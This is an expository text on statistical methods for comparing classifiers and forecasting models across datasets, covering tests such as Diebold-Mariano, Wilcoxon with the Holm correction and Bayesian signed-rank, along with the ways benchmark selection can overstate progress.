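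To show that two methods are about equal, one first has to decide what "about" means. A region of practical equivalence is a range of differences, declared in advance, that are too small to matter. Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2017), in *Time for a Change*, treat two classifiers as practically equivalent if their accuracies differ by less than 1 point. The researcher then compares the interval for the difference with the region:

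- If the whole interval lies inside the region, the methods are practically equivalent.
- If the whole interval lies outside, one method is better by an amount that matters.
- If the interval crosses a boundary, the data can't decide.

The interval from −0.55 to 2.55 crosses the upper boundary of 1 point, so the result is inconclusive. If the mean gain had been 0.1 points and the standard deviation 0.5, the interval would be −0.29 to 0.49, and the researcher could call the methods practically equivalent.

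A Bayesian version of the corrected test gives probabilities for the true gain instead of a p-value. With a prior that favours no particular value, the true gain has a t-distribution centred on the observed gain, with the corrected standard error as its scale. In the example, the probability is about 50% that the new method is better by more than 1 point, 49% that the two are practically equivalent (within 1 point), and under 1% that the baseline is better by more than 1 point. These probabilities are more useful than a p-value to someone choosing a method, because they show that trying the new one carries little risk of losing accuracy.

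The width of the region should depend on the application and the cost of each method, and 1 point is only a convention. One point of accuracy may matter a great deal in screening heartbeats but very little in sorting gestures for a game. A company that needs at least a 5% gain to justify the cost of PatchTST's extra computing time could set its region at 5%, and PatchTST's 3% lead over a plain network on the Electricity data would then fall inside it. If researchers choose the region after seeing the results, they can make it wide enough to call any two methods equivalent.

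### Overlapping forecast windows

Random resampling usually breaks the time order that a forecasting test depends on, so researchers compare forecasts over successive test windows. For each window $t$, the loss difference $d_t$ is the baseline's error minus the new method's error, using squared or absolute error, whichever the claim is about. Errors in different channels at the same moment tend to rise and fall together, so it is safest to average over channels to get one difference per window.

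The differences in error between the two methods are usually correlated across neighbouring windows. With a horizon of 96 hours and windows that start one hour apart, neighbouring windows share 95 of the 96 values they forecast, so a storm that one method handles badly will affect the errors in dozens of windows. Even if the windows don't overlap, a method that misjudges demand on Monday because of a heatwave will probably misjudge it on Tuesday.

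Suppose the correlation between neighbouring differences is 0.8 and falls by the same factor with each further step, so it is 0.64 two windows apart and 0.51 three windows apart. Statisticians call this first-order autocorrelation. The variance of the mean over $n$ windows is larger than it would be for independent differences by a factor of approximately

$$1 + 2(0.8 + 0.8^2 + 0.8^3 + \dots) = \frac{1+0.8}{1-0.8} = 9.$$

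So 900 windows estimate the mean only as precisely as 900/9 = 100 independent ones would, and the effective sample size is 100. If the average difference is 0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.1, the ordinary standard error is 0.1/30 and $t$ is 3. The correct standard error is 0.1/10, which gives a $t$ of 1.

Long horizons make this problem much worse. The standard test period for the hourly ETT datasets has 2,880 hours, which gives 2,161 windows at a horizon of 720, but only four of those forecast windows can fit without overlapping. An average over all 2,161 therefore rests on roughly four separate trials. The only remedy is a longer test period, because no statistical test can make up for so few trials.

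### The Diebold-Mariano test

Diebold and Mariano (1995), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy*, introduced the standard test for this situation. It is a t-test with a variance that includes the correlations:

$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat V/n}}, \qquad \hat V = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_k.$$

Here $\hat\gamma_0$ is the variance of the loss differences, $\hat\gamma_k$ is the covariance between differences $k$ windows apart, and $h$ is the horizon. For large samples, a statistic beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level, based on the normal distribution.

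The sum stops at $h-1$ because the error of an ideal $h$-step forecast comes only from events in the $h$ steps after the forecast origin. Two origins at least $h$ steps apart share no such events, so their errors are uncorrelated. Real forecasts are rarely ideal, especially those from simple baselines. A seasonal naive forecast that ignores a heatwave makes similar errors for as long as the heatwave lasts. With one-step forecasts, the formula includes no covariances, so it would still give 3 in the example with 900 windows.

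It therefore helps to plot the correlations of the loss differences and extend the sum until they are close to zero. Adding terms can make the estimated variance negative. A common remedy is to give the covariances weights that shrink steadily with distance in time, which guarantees that the estimate is at least zero.

The test also raises too many false alarms when there are few forecasts or the horizon is long. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the Equality of Prediction Mean Squared Errors*, proposed multiplying the statistic by

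$$\sqrt{\frac{n+1-2h+h(h-1)/n}{n}}$$

and comparing the result with a t-distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. For 48 monthly forecast origins and a horizon of 12 months, the factor is 0.76. A Diebold-Mariano statistic of 2.20, which looks significant, becomes 1.67, well short of the 2.01 that it now needs. For 900 one-step forecasts, the factor is 0.999 and changes nothing.

### The block bootstrap

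A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed data with replacement. Drawing single windows would destroy the correlation between neighbours and repeat the error of the ordinary t-test. The block bootstrap draws runs of consecutive windows instead:

1. Choose a block length, such as 30 windows.
2. Pick 30 random starting points in the 900 loss differences, and join the 30 blocks that begin there into a new series of 900.
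3. Compute the mean of the new series.
4. Repeat this several thousand times, and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the means.

If that range excludes zero, the difference is significant at about the 5% level. You can also compare the range with a region of practical equivalence.

Blocks that are too short lead to an underestimate of the variance of the mean, because they break the correlation between windows at every join. With first-order autocorrelation of 0.8, blocks of 10 windows recover only about 60% of the true variance, blocks of 30 recover 85%, and blocks of 100 recover 96%. But longer blocks leave fewer separate pieces to draw from. Only nine separate blocks of 100 fit into 900 windows, so the estimate would be very uncertain. Trying several lengths shows whether the conclusion depends on the choice. For forecasts with a long horizon, a block should be at least as long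 as the horizon.

Unlike the Diebold-Mariano test, the bootstrap works for scores that are not simple averages, such as the skill score. To get an interval for the skill score, one draws the same blocks from both methods' errors, which keeps the two errors for each window paired, and recomputes the score for each resample.

### Comparing forecasts and comparing models

Diebold returned to the test in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (2015), partly because he thought researchers were misusing it. He and Mariano had designed it to compare forecasts. It needs only the forecasts' errors, so the forecasts can come from a survey, a market price or an expert instead of a model. Researchers had since used it to compare models, by holding back part of the data and testing each model's forecasts of that part.

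A significant Diebold-Mariano result shows that one set of forecasts was more accurate than another by more than chance would explain over a period like the test period. It doesn't show that the model behind them describes the data better, or that it would be more accurate again after training on other data. Dietterich makes a similar distinction between a trained classifier and a learning algorithm. Diebold argued that models are usually better compared on the whole sample, because holding data back wastes information.

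That advice suits small econometric models, for which statisticians have tests and criteria that use the full sample. It is hard to follow for a neural network with half a million weights, which can fit its training data almost perfectly. For such a network, held-out forecasts are the most practical evidence available, but the conclusion should be about the forecasts.

The difference matters in practice when the baseline is a special case of the new model, as the seasonal naive forecast is of a linear layer. If the layer's extra weights had no predictive value, the fitted layer would approach the seasonal naive forecast as the training data grew, and the loss differences would shrink towards zero. The normal distribution can then be a poor approximation to the distribution of the Diebold-Mariano statistic. With limited training data, the layer would also do slightly worse than the baseline,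 because it has to estimate weights that the baseline fixes in advance. For the same reason, a layer whose extra weights would help with more training data can still forecast worse than the baseline.

### What random seeds measure

Many deep-learning papers report the standard deviation of each network's results over three or five random seeds. Changing the seed changes the starting weights and usually the order of the training data, but the training series and the test windows stay the same. The standard deviation therefore measures only one of Dietterich's four sources of variation, the randomness inside the algorithm.

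Suppose a network has an average MSE of 0.350 over ten seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.002, and an exact linear regression has an MSE of 0.354. A t-test over the seeds gives a t-statistic of $0.004/(0.002/\sqrt{10}) \approx 6.3$. This is good evidence that the network would beat the regression on the same test windows if it were trained again, but it is no evidence about how the two would compare on next year's data.

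That requires the difference between the two methods on each window. Suppose these differences have a standard deviation of 0.06 across 900 windows, with the same autocorrelation of 0.8. The standard error of the mean difference is then 0.06/10, or 0.006, so $t$ is 0.67. The uncertainty from the seeds is only about a tenth as large, so running a hundred more seeds would make no useful difference.

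The analysis should include variation from both the data and the random seed. In forecasting, the simplest way is to average the network's loss over its seeds in each window and then run the Diebold-Mariano test or the block bootstrap on the averaged losses. Averaging the forecasts instead would create an ensemble, which is a different method. In classification, each resample can have its own seed, so that the 30 paired differences already include the effect of the starting weights.

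## Comparing methods across many datasets

Even a well-tested result on one dataset is weak evidence about results on another, so papers usually compare methods on many datasets. Testing five classifiers on the 128 UCR datasets produces 640 accuracies, which need summarizing before a reader can choose a classifier. The obvious summary is each classifier's average accuracy over the datasets.

### Why average accuracy can mislead

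*Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) set out what became the standard procedure for comparing methods across many datasets. Demšar gives two reasons not to average scores across datasets. First, the scores may not be comparable. A one-point gain in accuracy removes half the errors at 98% but only one in forty at 60%. Second, a single dataset can outweigh the rest. A method that beats another by 1 point on nine datasets but trails it by 20 on the tenth has the lower average. Demšar accepts averages when the datasets are closely related, such as records of one disease from several hospitals.

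Averaging across datasets is even riskier for forecasting errors, which have no common scale. A 10% change on a dataset with an MSE of 0.8 affects the average more than a 50% change on one with an MSE of 0.15.

Average accuracy and average rank can favour different classifiers. In *Simulated Data Experiments for Time Series Classification Part 1*, Bagnall, Bostrom and colleagues (2017) ran ten classifiers on 200 simulated datasets containing stretched shapes. RISE, which uses frequency features from random intervals of a series, had an average accuracy of 95.2%, against 94.0% for the Elastic Ensemble, a set of nearest-neighbour classifiers. The Elastic Ensemble had a slightly better average rank (4.65 against 4.71) because it did well on most datasets, but it failed badly on some, so someone who wants to avoid bad failures would choose RISE.

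Comparing methods across datasets avoids the problem of overlapping training sets from the last section. Each dataset is one observation, and researchers use resamples only to get a reliable score for it, so the test needs no correction for the overlap. However, ten datasets with 30 resamples each still give a sample size of ten.

Some papers count only the datasets on which a difference is statistically significant. Demšar shows why this discards evidence. If method A beats method B on all of 1,000 independent datasets, but never significantly, chance could explain any one of those wins but not all of them. Similarly, Henderson and Fulcher report many ties between feature libraries on individual datasets, but these ties don't prove that the libraries are equal overall.

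### Tests for two methods

The sign test counts the datasets on which each method wins. If two methods are equally good, each should win on about half. The test ignores the size of the wins, so it works for any kind of score but has little power.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also takes into account which differences between the two methods are larger. It ranks the differences from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs, then adds up the ranks of the wins and the ranks of the losses separately. If the methods are equally good, the two sums should be similar.

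Demšar's example compares two versions of C4.5, a program that learns decision trees, on 14 datasets. One version fixes the minimum number of training examples in a leaf, and the other tunes it. Tuning helped on ten datasets, hurt on two and made no difference on two. The differences are ranked by size, so the largest gain gets rank 14, and the two losses get ranks 7 and 3.5. With the ranks of the two ties split evenly, the wins add up to 93 and the losses to 12. For 14 datasets, the result is significant at the 5% level if the smaller sum is 21 or less, so the tuned version is better. The sign test counts 11 wins out of 14, with one of the two ties counted as a win. That is just significant according to Demšar's table, which uses a normal approximation, but the exact p-value is 0.057.

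The Wilcoxon test can replace the t-test here because it doesn't require normally distributed differences and is less affected by a few extreme datasets. It does assume that the differences are symmetric around their centre. In Demšar's experiments on 1,000 random selections of ten datasets, it almost always gave lower p-values than the t-test, and the sign test was the weakest. Dau and colleagues note that the t-test's problems mostly disappear with more than 30 datasets, but they still recommend Wilcoxon, partly "to satisfy reviewers".

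Both tests need at least six datasets to reach significance at the 5% level. With five, a method that wins on all of them gets a two-sided p-value of 0.0625, the smallest possible.

### Ranks and the critical difference diagram

With seven methods there are 21 pairs to compare. If all seven were equally good and the 21 tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 66%. The tests share methods, so the true figure is somewhat lower, but it is far above 5%. Demšar therefore recommends one test of all methods together before any test of pairs:

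1. On each dataset, give the best method rank 1, the next rank 2, and so on. Tied methods share the average of their ranks.
2. Average each method's ranks over the datasets.
3. Run the Friedman test, which checks whether the average ranks differ by more than chance would produce if all methods were equally good.
4. If they do, run a post-hoc test, which looks for the pairs that differ.

For $k$ methods on $N$ datasets with average ranks $R_1, \dots, R_k$, the Friedman statistic is

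$$\chi_F^2 = \frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\left[\sum_j R_j^2 - \frac{k(k+1)^2}{4}\right].$$

This version finds too few real differences, so Demšar uses an improvement by Iman and Davenport:

$$F_F = \frac{(N-1)\chi_F^2}{N(k-1)-\chi_F^2}.$$

In a second example he adds two more versions of C4.5 on the same 14 datasets. The average ranks are 3.143 for the untuned program, 2.000 with the group size tuned, 2.893 with a second setting tuned, and 1.964 with both tuned. These ranks give $\chi_F^2 = 9.28$ and $F_F = 3.69$. $F_F$ exceeds the critical value of 2.85, so at least some of the four versions differ.

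For the post-hoc step Demšar uses the Nemenyi test. Two methods differ significantly if their average ranks are at least one critical difference apart:

$$CD = q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}},$$

where $q$ is 2.569 for four methods at the 5% level. The critical difference here is 1.25. The best and worst versions are only 1.18 apart, so the Nemenyi test finds no differing pair, even though the Friedman test found a difference somewhere.

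The result changes if the researcher planned from the start to compare each tuned version only with the untuned one. That leaves three comparisons instead of six, with p-values of 0.016, 0.019 and 0.607. The first two are significant under the Holm correction, explained below. Likewise, a paper that introduces one new method should compare it with each baseline but not test the baselines against one another.

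Demšar also introduced the critical difference diagram, which places methods along a line by average rank and uses a thick bar to join those that are not significantly different. The diagram stays small however many datasets there are, and it became the usual way to report time-series classification results.

### How other methods change a ranking

A method's average rank depends on which other methods are in the study. In the example below, the numbers are accuracies in percent.

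| Dataset | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 80 | 70 | 69 |
| 2 | 76 | 75 | 65 | 64 |
| 3 | 91 | 90 | 80 | 79 |
| 4 | 70 | 80 | 76 | 74 |
| 5 | 60 | 72 | 68 | 65 |
| Average rank, A and B only | **1.4** | 1.6 | | |
| Average rank, all four | 2.2 | **1.6** | 2.6 | 3.6 |

If method A narrowly beats method B on three datasets and loses to it on two, A has the better average rank. Adding methods C and D can reverse this order. If both are worse than A and B on the first three datasets but fall between B and A on the last two, A drops to fourth place on those two, and B has the better average rank even though the accuracies of A and B haven't changed.

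The distance between two methods' ranks depends on how many other methods fall between them, which a researcher can influence unintentionally. B's wins are much larger, which could justify the new order, but the ranks reflect this only because C and D happen to lie in the gap.

Ablations, for example, often add weaker versions of the new method to the table. Suppose a new method and four such variants are compared with one baseline on ten datasets. On seven datasets, the baseline comes first and the new method second. On the other three, the new method comes first and the baseline comes last, behind all four variants. The new method's average rank is 1.7 and the baseline's is 2.5, so the new method leads the ranking even though the baseline beat it on seven of the ten datasets.

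Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, show that significance can change in the same way. In one of their examples, two methods each win on ten of 20 datasets by equal margins, so a direct test gives a p-value of 1. After they add three other methods, the average ranks of the original two differ by 1.5. This exceeds the critical difference of 1.4, so the Nemenyi test finds a significant difference.

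Adding other methods to a study can also make the test on average ranks miss a real difference. In a simulation with 20 datasets, the sign test detected a real difference between two methods 94% of the time. When the study also included three much better methods, the test on average ranks detected the same difference less than 5% of the time. The gap between the two methods' average ranks stayed the same, but the gap required for significance more than doubled.

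Benavoli and colleagues also found this instability with real classifiers. They compared naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, with a refined version of it on 54 datasets. They repeated the comparison in each of the ten groups of four that included both methods, drawn from a pool of seven classifiers. The difference was significant in seven of them. A Wilcoxon test uses only the two methods' results, so its p-value is 0.0002 whatever the group. The Nemenyi formula also assumes that every ordering of the methods is equally likely, a hypothesis the Friedman test has already rejected.

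### Pairwise Wilcoxon tests with the Holm correction

Benavoli et al. recommend replacing the Nemenyi test with a Wilcoxon or sign test on each pair of methods, and researchers in time-series classification have largely followed this advice. Bagnall et al. and Dau et al. still run the Friedman test and order the methods by average rank, but they use pairwise Wilcoxon tests with the Holm correction to draw the bars in the diagram.

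The Holm correction keeps the chance of any false positive across a set of tests at or below 5%. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, then checks whether the smallest is below $0.05/m$, the next below $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on. It stops at the first p-value that fails its check and treats that result and all those with larger p-values as not significant.

A Wilcoxon p-value for A against B doesn't depend on the other methods, but the threshold does. Suppose it is 0.02:

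| Methods in the study | A–B | A–C | B–C | A against B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.02 | | | Significant (0.02 < 0.05) |
| With C, about as good as both | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.40 | Not significant (0.02 > 0.0167) |
| With C, far worse than both | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.001 | Significant (0.02 < 0.05) |

In the second row, 0.02 is the smallest of three p-values, so it has to be below 0.05/3 to be significant. In the third row, the two comparisons with C have smaller p-values and are significant, so A against B is tested at the full 5% level. Including a very bad method can therefore leave the difference between two other methods significant when including a comparable method would not.

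Some corrections lose less power. *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"* (García and Herrera, 2008) extends Demšar's work to comparisons of all pairs, where corrections can use the logical links between hypotheses. For example, if methods A and B differ, C can't be equal to both.

The diagram also can't always show the results of pairwise tests. Bagnall and colleagues warn that the lowest-ranked of three methods can be significantly worse than the middle one but not significantly worse than the best one. A bar joining the lowest and the best would then wrongly join the middle one too. This didn't happen in their own results.

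### Reporting every pair without a correction

Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023), in *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation*, tested how much the Holm correction matters in practice, using published results for 23 time-series classifiers on 108 UCR datasets. They fixed four classifiers, added each possible set of four from the other 19, and recorded which pairs among the fixed four differed significantly. The 3,876 sets produced four different patterns of significance, the most common of which appeared in 48% of cases.

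Replacing one classifier in a diagram reversed the ranking of two others. InceptionTime, an ensemble of convolutional networks, ranked ahead of the interval-based classifier DrCIF when the study included ResNet, a weaker network. When STSF, a weaker interval-based classifier, replaced ResNet, DrCIF moved ahead and the difference became significant.

Their alternative is a grid with one cell for each pair of methods. Each cell contains the mean difference in accuracy, the number of wins, ties and losses, and the uncorrected Wilcoxon p-value. The methods appear in order of average accuracy, so adding a method doesn't change the order of the others. The table below gives five of the ten pairs from their main example, with a column for the Holm correction over all ten. MultiROCKET is a successor to ROCKET, and H-InceptionTime adds hand-designed filters to InceptionTime.

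| Pair | Mean difference, points | Wins / ties / losses | Uncorrected p | Significant under Holm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiROCKET over ROCKET | 1.19 | 63 / 10 / 35 | 0.0023 | Yes |
| MultiROCKET over H-InceptionTime | 1.27 | 60 / 12 / 36 | 0.0149 | No |
| ROCKET over InceptionTime | 0.41 | 58 / 7 / 43 | 0.1549 | No |
| H-InceptionTime over InceptionTime | 0.33 | 51 / 21 / 36 | 0.0489 | No |
| InceptionTime over ResNet | 2.84 | 72 / 5 / 31 | 0.0001 | Yes |

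Eight of the ten pairs have a p-value below 0.05, and six remain significant after Holm correction. The grid is more informative than the bars of a diagram. For example, MultiROCKET's mean lead over H-InceptionTime is nearly the same as its lead over ROCKET, but the diagram would mark only the lead over ROCKET as significant.

Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues give several reasons for dropping the correction. Two studies with identical results for A and B should not reach opposite conclusions about them because one study included more methods. A researcher could also claim that a new method is "not significantly worse" than the best one by adding methods until the threshold is strict enough. And a proper correction would have to count every version of the new method that its developers tried and discarded, which nobody records. They suggest treating the p-value as a description of how consistently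 one method beat another on this benchmark, not as a prediction for new data.

Benavoli and colleagues want to keep the correction, and the case for it is strong. Ten equally good methods form 45 pairs, and about two of those will have a p-value below 0.05 by luck. A researcher can then write the abstract about those two. Researchers also discard versions without counting them, which is a reason to correct more. Adding methods to claim "not significantly worse" misleads only readers who take a non-significant result for equality, and a region of practical equivalence avoids that mistake. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues print p-values below 0.05 in bold by default, so many readers will treat them as significance tests. Ordering methods by average accuracy is also open to Demšar's objections to averaging.

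Most of the instability goes away if researchers name the comparisons in advance. If a paper is about one new method and four baselines, the correction covers four tests, however many other rows the table has. Whether the correction is needed also depends on the claim. Researchers need it to claim that the new method beats at least one of the baselines, because four tests give four chances of a false positive. They can claim that it beats all four without a correction if every test is significant at the 5% level. If one baseline is in fact equally good, that claim is false, but the test against that baseline has only a 5% chance of a false positive. Printing the uncorrected p-values next to the number of planned tests lets readers apply either rule.

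### Bayesian signed-rank tests

A p-value doesn't measure the size of a gain. If one method were 0.01 points more accurate than another on most of 108 datasets, the Wilcoxon test could give a tiny p-value for a difference that nobody would notice. Two methods are never exactly equal, so with enough datasets almost any pair will differ significantly. *Time for a Change* (Benavoli, Corani and colleagues, including Demšar) argues that researchers should abandon such tests, including those Demšar recommended in 2006, and instead estimate the probability that one method is better by an amount that matters.

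Their Bayesian signed-rank test starts from the differences between two methods on $q$ datasets, $z_1, \dots, z_q$, and a margin $r$, such as 1 point, below which a difference is too small to matter. It then works as follows:

1. Add one artificial difference, $z_0$, which stands for the prior belief and has little weight.
2. Draw random weights for all the differences that add up to 1. This imitates uncertainty about which kinds of dataset are common.
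3. Take every pair of differences, including each one with itself, and average the two. Add the product of their weights to one of three totals: "first method better" if the average is above $r$, "second method better" if it is below $-r$, and "equivalent" otherwise.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times. The probability of each outcome is the share of draws in which its total is the largest.

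For example, five datasets might have differences of 3, 2.2, 0.5, 0 and −2.2 points, with a margin of 1. With equal weights and no artificial difference, 12 of the 25 ordered pairs have averages above 1, ten within the margin and three below −1, so the totals are 48%, 40% and 12%. A draw that gives more weight to the last three datasets can make "equivalent" the largest total, and the final probabilities reflect how often that happens.

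Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues compare ROCKET and InceptionTime on the 108 UCR datasets and report a 77.7% probability that ROCKET is better and a 17.3% probability that the two are equivalent, which leaves 5% for InceptionTime. Many papers would have reported no difference, because the Wilcoxon p-value for the same pair is 0.15. The 77.7% is the confidence that "ROCKET better by more than the margin" is the most common of the three outcomes, not the chance that ROCKET wins on a new dataset. ROCKET won on 58 of the 108 datasets, or 54%.

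The test's result for two methods doesn't depend on any other methods, and it can support a claim that the two are equivalent. But it treats a margin of 1 point as meaning the same thing on a dataset where accuracy is 99% as on one where it is 60%, and the probabilities it gives depend on the margin chosen. In 2023, Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues wrote that Bayesian tests did not appear to be in wide use.

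### Combining forecast errors into one skill score

*fev-bench* avoids mixing scales by using ratios. For each task $r$, it divides a model's error $E_r$ by the error $B_r$ of the seasonal naive forecast. It then combines the ratios from $R$ tasks with a geometric mean:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \exp\left(\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\log\frac{E_r}{B_r}\right).$$

The benchmark limits each ratio to between 0.01 and 100 so that one extreme forecast can't decide the result. If a model crashes or runs out of time on a task, the benchmark assigns it the seasonal naive forecast's error for that task.

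The geometric mean of error ratios gives a consistent comparison whichever model is the baseline. Suppose model P has half the error of model Q on one task and twice its error on another. The ordinary average of the ratios is 1.25 whether P is compared to Q or Q to P, so each model looks 25% worse than the other. The geometric mean is 1 both ways. For the same reason, replacing the seasonal naive forecast with another baseline changes every skill score but not the order of the models, as long as no ratio reaches the limits.

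*fev-bench* also reports an average win rate, which is a rescaled average rank. With $M$ models and average rank $\bar R$, the win rate is $(M-\bar R)/(M-1)$. It has the same weakness as ranks, because it depends on which other models are included. In the example above, A's win rate is 60% and B's is 40% when only those two are compared, but B's rises to 80% after C and D join, while A's stays at 60%. To avoid this, *fev-bench* adds pairwise comparisons, which don't depend on the other models.

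To measure uncertainty, they use a bootstrap that resamples whole tasks instead of blocks of forecast windows. In each of 1,000 draws, they sample 100 tasks with replacement and recompute one model's win rate and skill score against another. If the 95% interval for the win rate lies entirely above 50%, the first model beats the second consistently across different selections of tasks. The interval for the skill score also gives the likely size of the gain, which a critical difference diagram doesn't. By this check, only the top-ranked model has a clear lead, while the intervals of the next two overlap heavily.

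The bootstrap measures only the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. It treats each task's error as fixed, so if a model's error on a task was low because of one unusual test period, that same low error is used in every draw that includes the task.

### Datasets that are not independent

All of these methods treat each dataset as independent evidence. Many collections break this assumption, most clearly the ETT datasets. If a new model wins all 16 usual ETT comparisons, a sign test gives a p-value of 0.00003. But the data come from only two electricity transformers, and two independent wins out of two give a p-value of 0.5.

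*fev-bench* uses each dataset at only one horizon, which removes one source of repetition, but some of its tasks still share a source. It includes data from the same two electrical transformers at four sampling rates, from 15 minutes to one week. The electricity series from the Texas grid operator ERCOT also appear at four rates, the M5 sales at three, and 15 tasks come from a single collection of cloud-monitoring data. A bootstrap that draws tasks one by one treats these as unrelated, so its intervals are probably too narrow. Drawing whole sources with all their tasks would fix this, just as the block bootstrap handles neighbouring forecast windows. *fev-bench* does report that the ranking stayed nearly the same when every field of application, or every group of sampling rates, had equal weight. This shows that no large group drives the ranking, but it doesn't widen the intervals.

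The UCR archive has families of related datasets. Several use outlines of finger bones, for example, and a method that suits one of these is likely to suit the others.

### What an archive is a sample of

A significance test over datasets supports a conclusion about the wider population the datasets represent. For the UCR archive, that population is hard to describe. Dau and colleagues, who maintain it, say that it leans towards the interests of its founder, Eamonn Keogh, including insects, anthropology and astronomy, and later towards those of Anthony Bagnall, who added many series made from images. It is also biased towards data that someone could produce with a cheap scanner or camera. It contains no data with privacy restrictions, and few researchers donated data even when the maintainers asked. A small p-value on the archive is therefore good evidence about the next dataset its maintainers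 would add, but much weaker evidence about a hospital's patient records.

Researchers also develop their methods on the same archive and keep the versions that do well there. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues argue that the results are then no longer a random sample, which is their main reason for treating p-values as descriptive.

The choice of datasets can mislead more than any choice of statistical test. Dau and colleagues invented a deliberately bad classifier that throws away the first quarter of every series and then uses the Euclidean distance. They listed 20 archive datasets, five of them finger-bone outlines, on which it beat the ordinary Euclidean distance. A sign test on those 20 wins gives a p-value of about 0.000002. Across all 85 datasets then in the archive, the bad classifier won by at least 1 point on only 19, and its losses were generally larger than its wins. Dau and colleagues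 ask researchers to test on the whole archive or explain why not. They accept, for example, that a method is too slow for the large datasets or works only on heartbeats.

### Which method answers which question

The summaries often disagree because they measure different things.

| Method | Question it answers | Can other methods in the study change the result for A and B? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference in accuracy | How many points does A gain on average, if a point is worth the same everywhere? | No |
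| Average rank or win rate | How often does A beat the other methods in this study? | Yes |
| Friedman test | Do any of the methods differ? | Yes |
| Wilcoxon test on one pair | Does A beat B consistently across datasets? | No |
| Wilcoxon tests with Holm | Which pairs differ, if even one false positive would be a problem? | Yes, through the threshold |
| Bayesian signed-rank test | How probable is it that A is better than B by an amount that matters? | No |
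| Skill score with a bootstrap over tasks | By what share does A reduce B's error, and how much does that depend on the tasks? | No |

Average ranks suit a survey of many methods, where no particular pair is of interest. A claim that a new method beats a simple baseline needs a direct comparison of the two. For classification, that means reporting the wins and losses, the mean difference, and a Wilcoxon or Bayesian signed-rank test. For forecasting, it means reporting a skill score against the strongest baseline, with an interval from a bootstrap that keeps related tasks together.

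These summaries don't show which datasets a method suits. ROCKET lost to InceptionTime on 43 of the 108 UCR datasets, so InceptionTime is the better choice for someone whose data resemble those 43. Henderson and Fulcher developed their normalized performance score for this reason, and publishing a table of every method's score on every dataset alongside a paper serves the same purpose.

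## How benchmark gains can overstate progress

By the time a researcher runs the tests in the last two sections, someone has already chosen the datasets and the competing models, and has usually discarded several versions of the new method. Those choices can produce a gain that passes every test but that nobody else can reproduce on their own data.

A new best score can reflect a better method, luck, or a test setting (the datasets, horizons, error measures and competing models) that favors the method. Most published gains probably mix all three. When someone adopts the method, the gain from better design carries over, the gain from the test setting carries over only if their own data resemble it, and the gain from luck does not carry over.

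### Choosing the datasets

Dau and colleagues made a deliberately bad classifier look good by listing 20 archive datasets on which it won. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque et al., 2024) tests how good each of 13 forecasting methods can look when only some of its results on 13 datasets are reported. There are 715 ways to choose four of the 13 datasets. Six of the methods (46%) come first on at least one of those sets of four, and ten (77%) rank in the top three on at least one.

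The 46% is an upper limit on what selection can do, not an estimate of how often researchers select this way, since finding the most flattering four datasets requires searching all 715 combinations. A milder form of selection can happen without bad intent, when a team develops its method on a few datasets, keeps the design that does well there, and reports results on those same datasets. Testing on more datasets reduces the problem. According to Roque and colleagues, going from three to six cuts the risk of naming the wrong method as best by about 40%.

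The choice of datasets can change rankings because methods have different strengths. In the TIME benchmark, Qiao and colleagues found that Toto ranked third on series whose statistical behaviour drifts and sixth on stationary ones. Chronos-2 led on the stationary series, but TimesFM-2.5 beat it on the others. The order of the two best models therefore depends on the benchmark's mix of series, which mostly depends on what data the organisers could get.

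### Horizons, error measures and rivals

Papers that introduce long-horizon forecasting models report that their models win a very high share of comparisons. Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025), in *There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, collected the share of MSE comparisons that five well-known models won in the papers introducing them. They then ran all five on 14 datasets from energy, finance, transport, health and the environment. They gave each model 40 tuning trials, which also tuned the look-back window, and used three random seeds for the final runs.

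| Model | MSE comparisons won in its own paper | Average MSE rank after equal tuning (1 is best, 5 worst) |
|---|---|---|
| DLinear (2022) | 50.0% | 3.21 |
| PatchTST (2023) | 87.5% | 2.93 |
| TimeMixer (2024) | 93.8% | 3.00 |
| iTransformer (2024) | 33.3% | 2.93 |
| TimeXer (2024) | 85.7% | 2.93 |

Five identical models would each have an average rank of 3. Real improvement from each model to the next could explain the high win rates in successive papers, but then the newer models should have clearly better ranks here, and they don't. The detailed results give TimeMixer exactly the same errors on ETTm2 and on Electricity. This is probably a copying mistake, and it could shift TimeMixer's average rank by up to about 0.2. The journal version, *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2026), extends the study to eight models and about 5,000 trained networks and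 reaches the same conclusion.

Brigato and colleagues then looked for small changes that would make one model the clear winner. Averaged over all 14 datasets, iTransformer's MSE is 20% lower than that of TimeXer, the next best model. Almost all of this lead comes from MotorImagery, a set of brain recordings, where iTransformer's error is less than half that of any other model. Without that dataset, iTransformer still ranks first, but its lead falls below 1%. A single dataset makes TimeMixer look worse instead. Its training failed on the exchange-rate data, so its average MSE is 2,408, although its average rank is ordinary.

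Dropping a horizon changes which model wins. On six of the datasets, TimeXer is best without the 96-step or the 192-step results, iTransformer without the 720-step results, and DLinear without the 336-step results. DLinear's win is the strangest, because it is the worst of the four models when all horizons count (0.422, against 0.384 for PatchTST and TimeXer). The published averages imply that its error was about 0.68 at 336 steps and 0.47 at 720. Errors normally grow with the horizon, so one of DLinear's 336-step runs probably went badly wrong. The other changes of winner involve gaps of 0.001 to 0.004.

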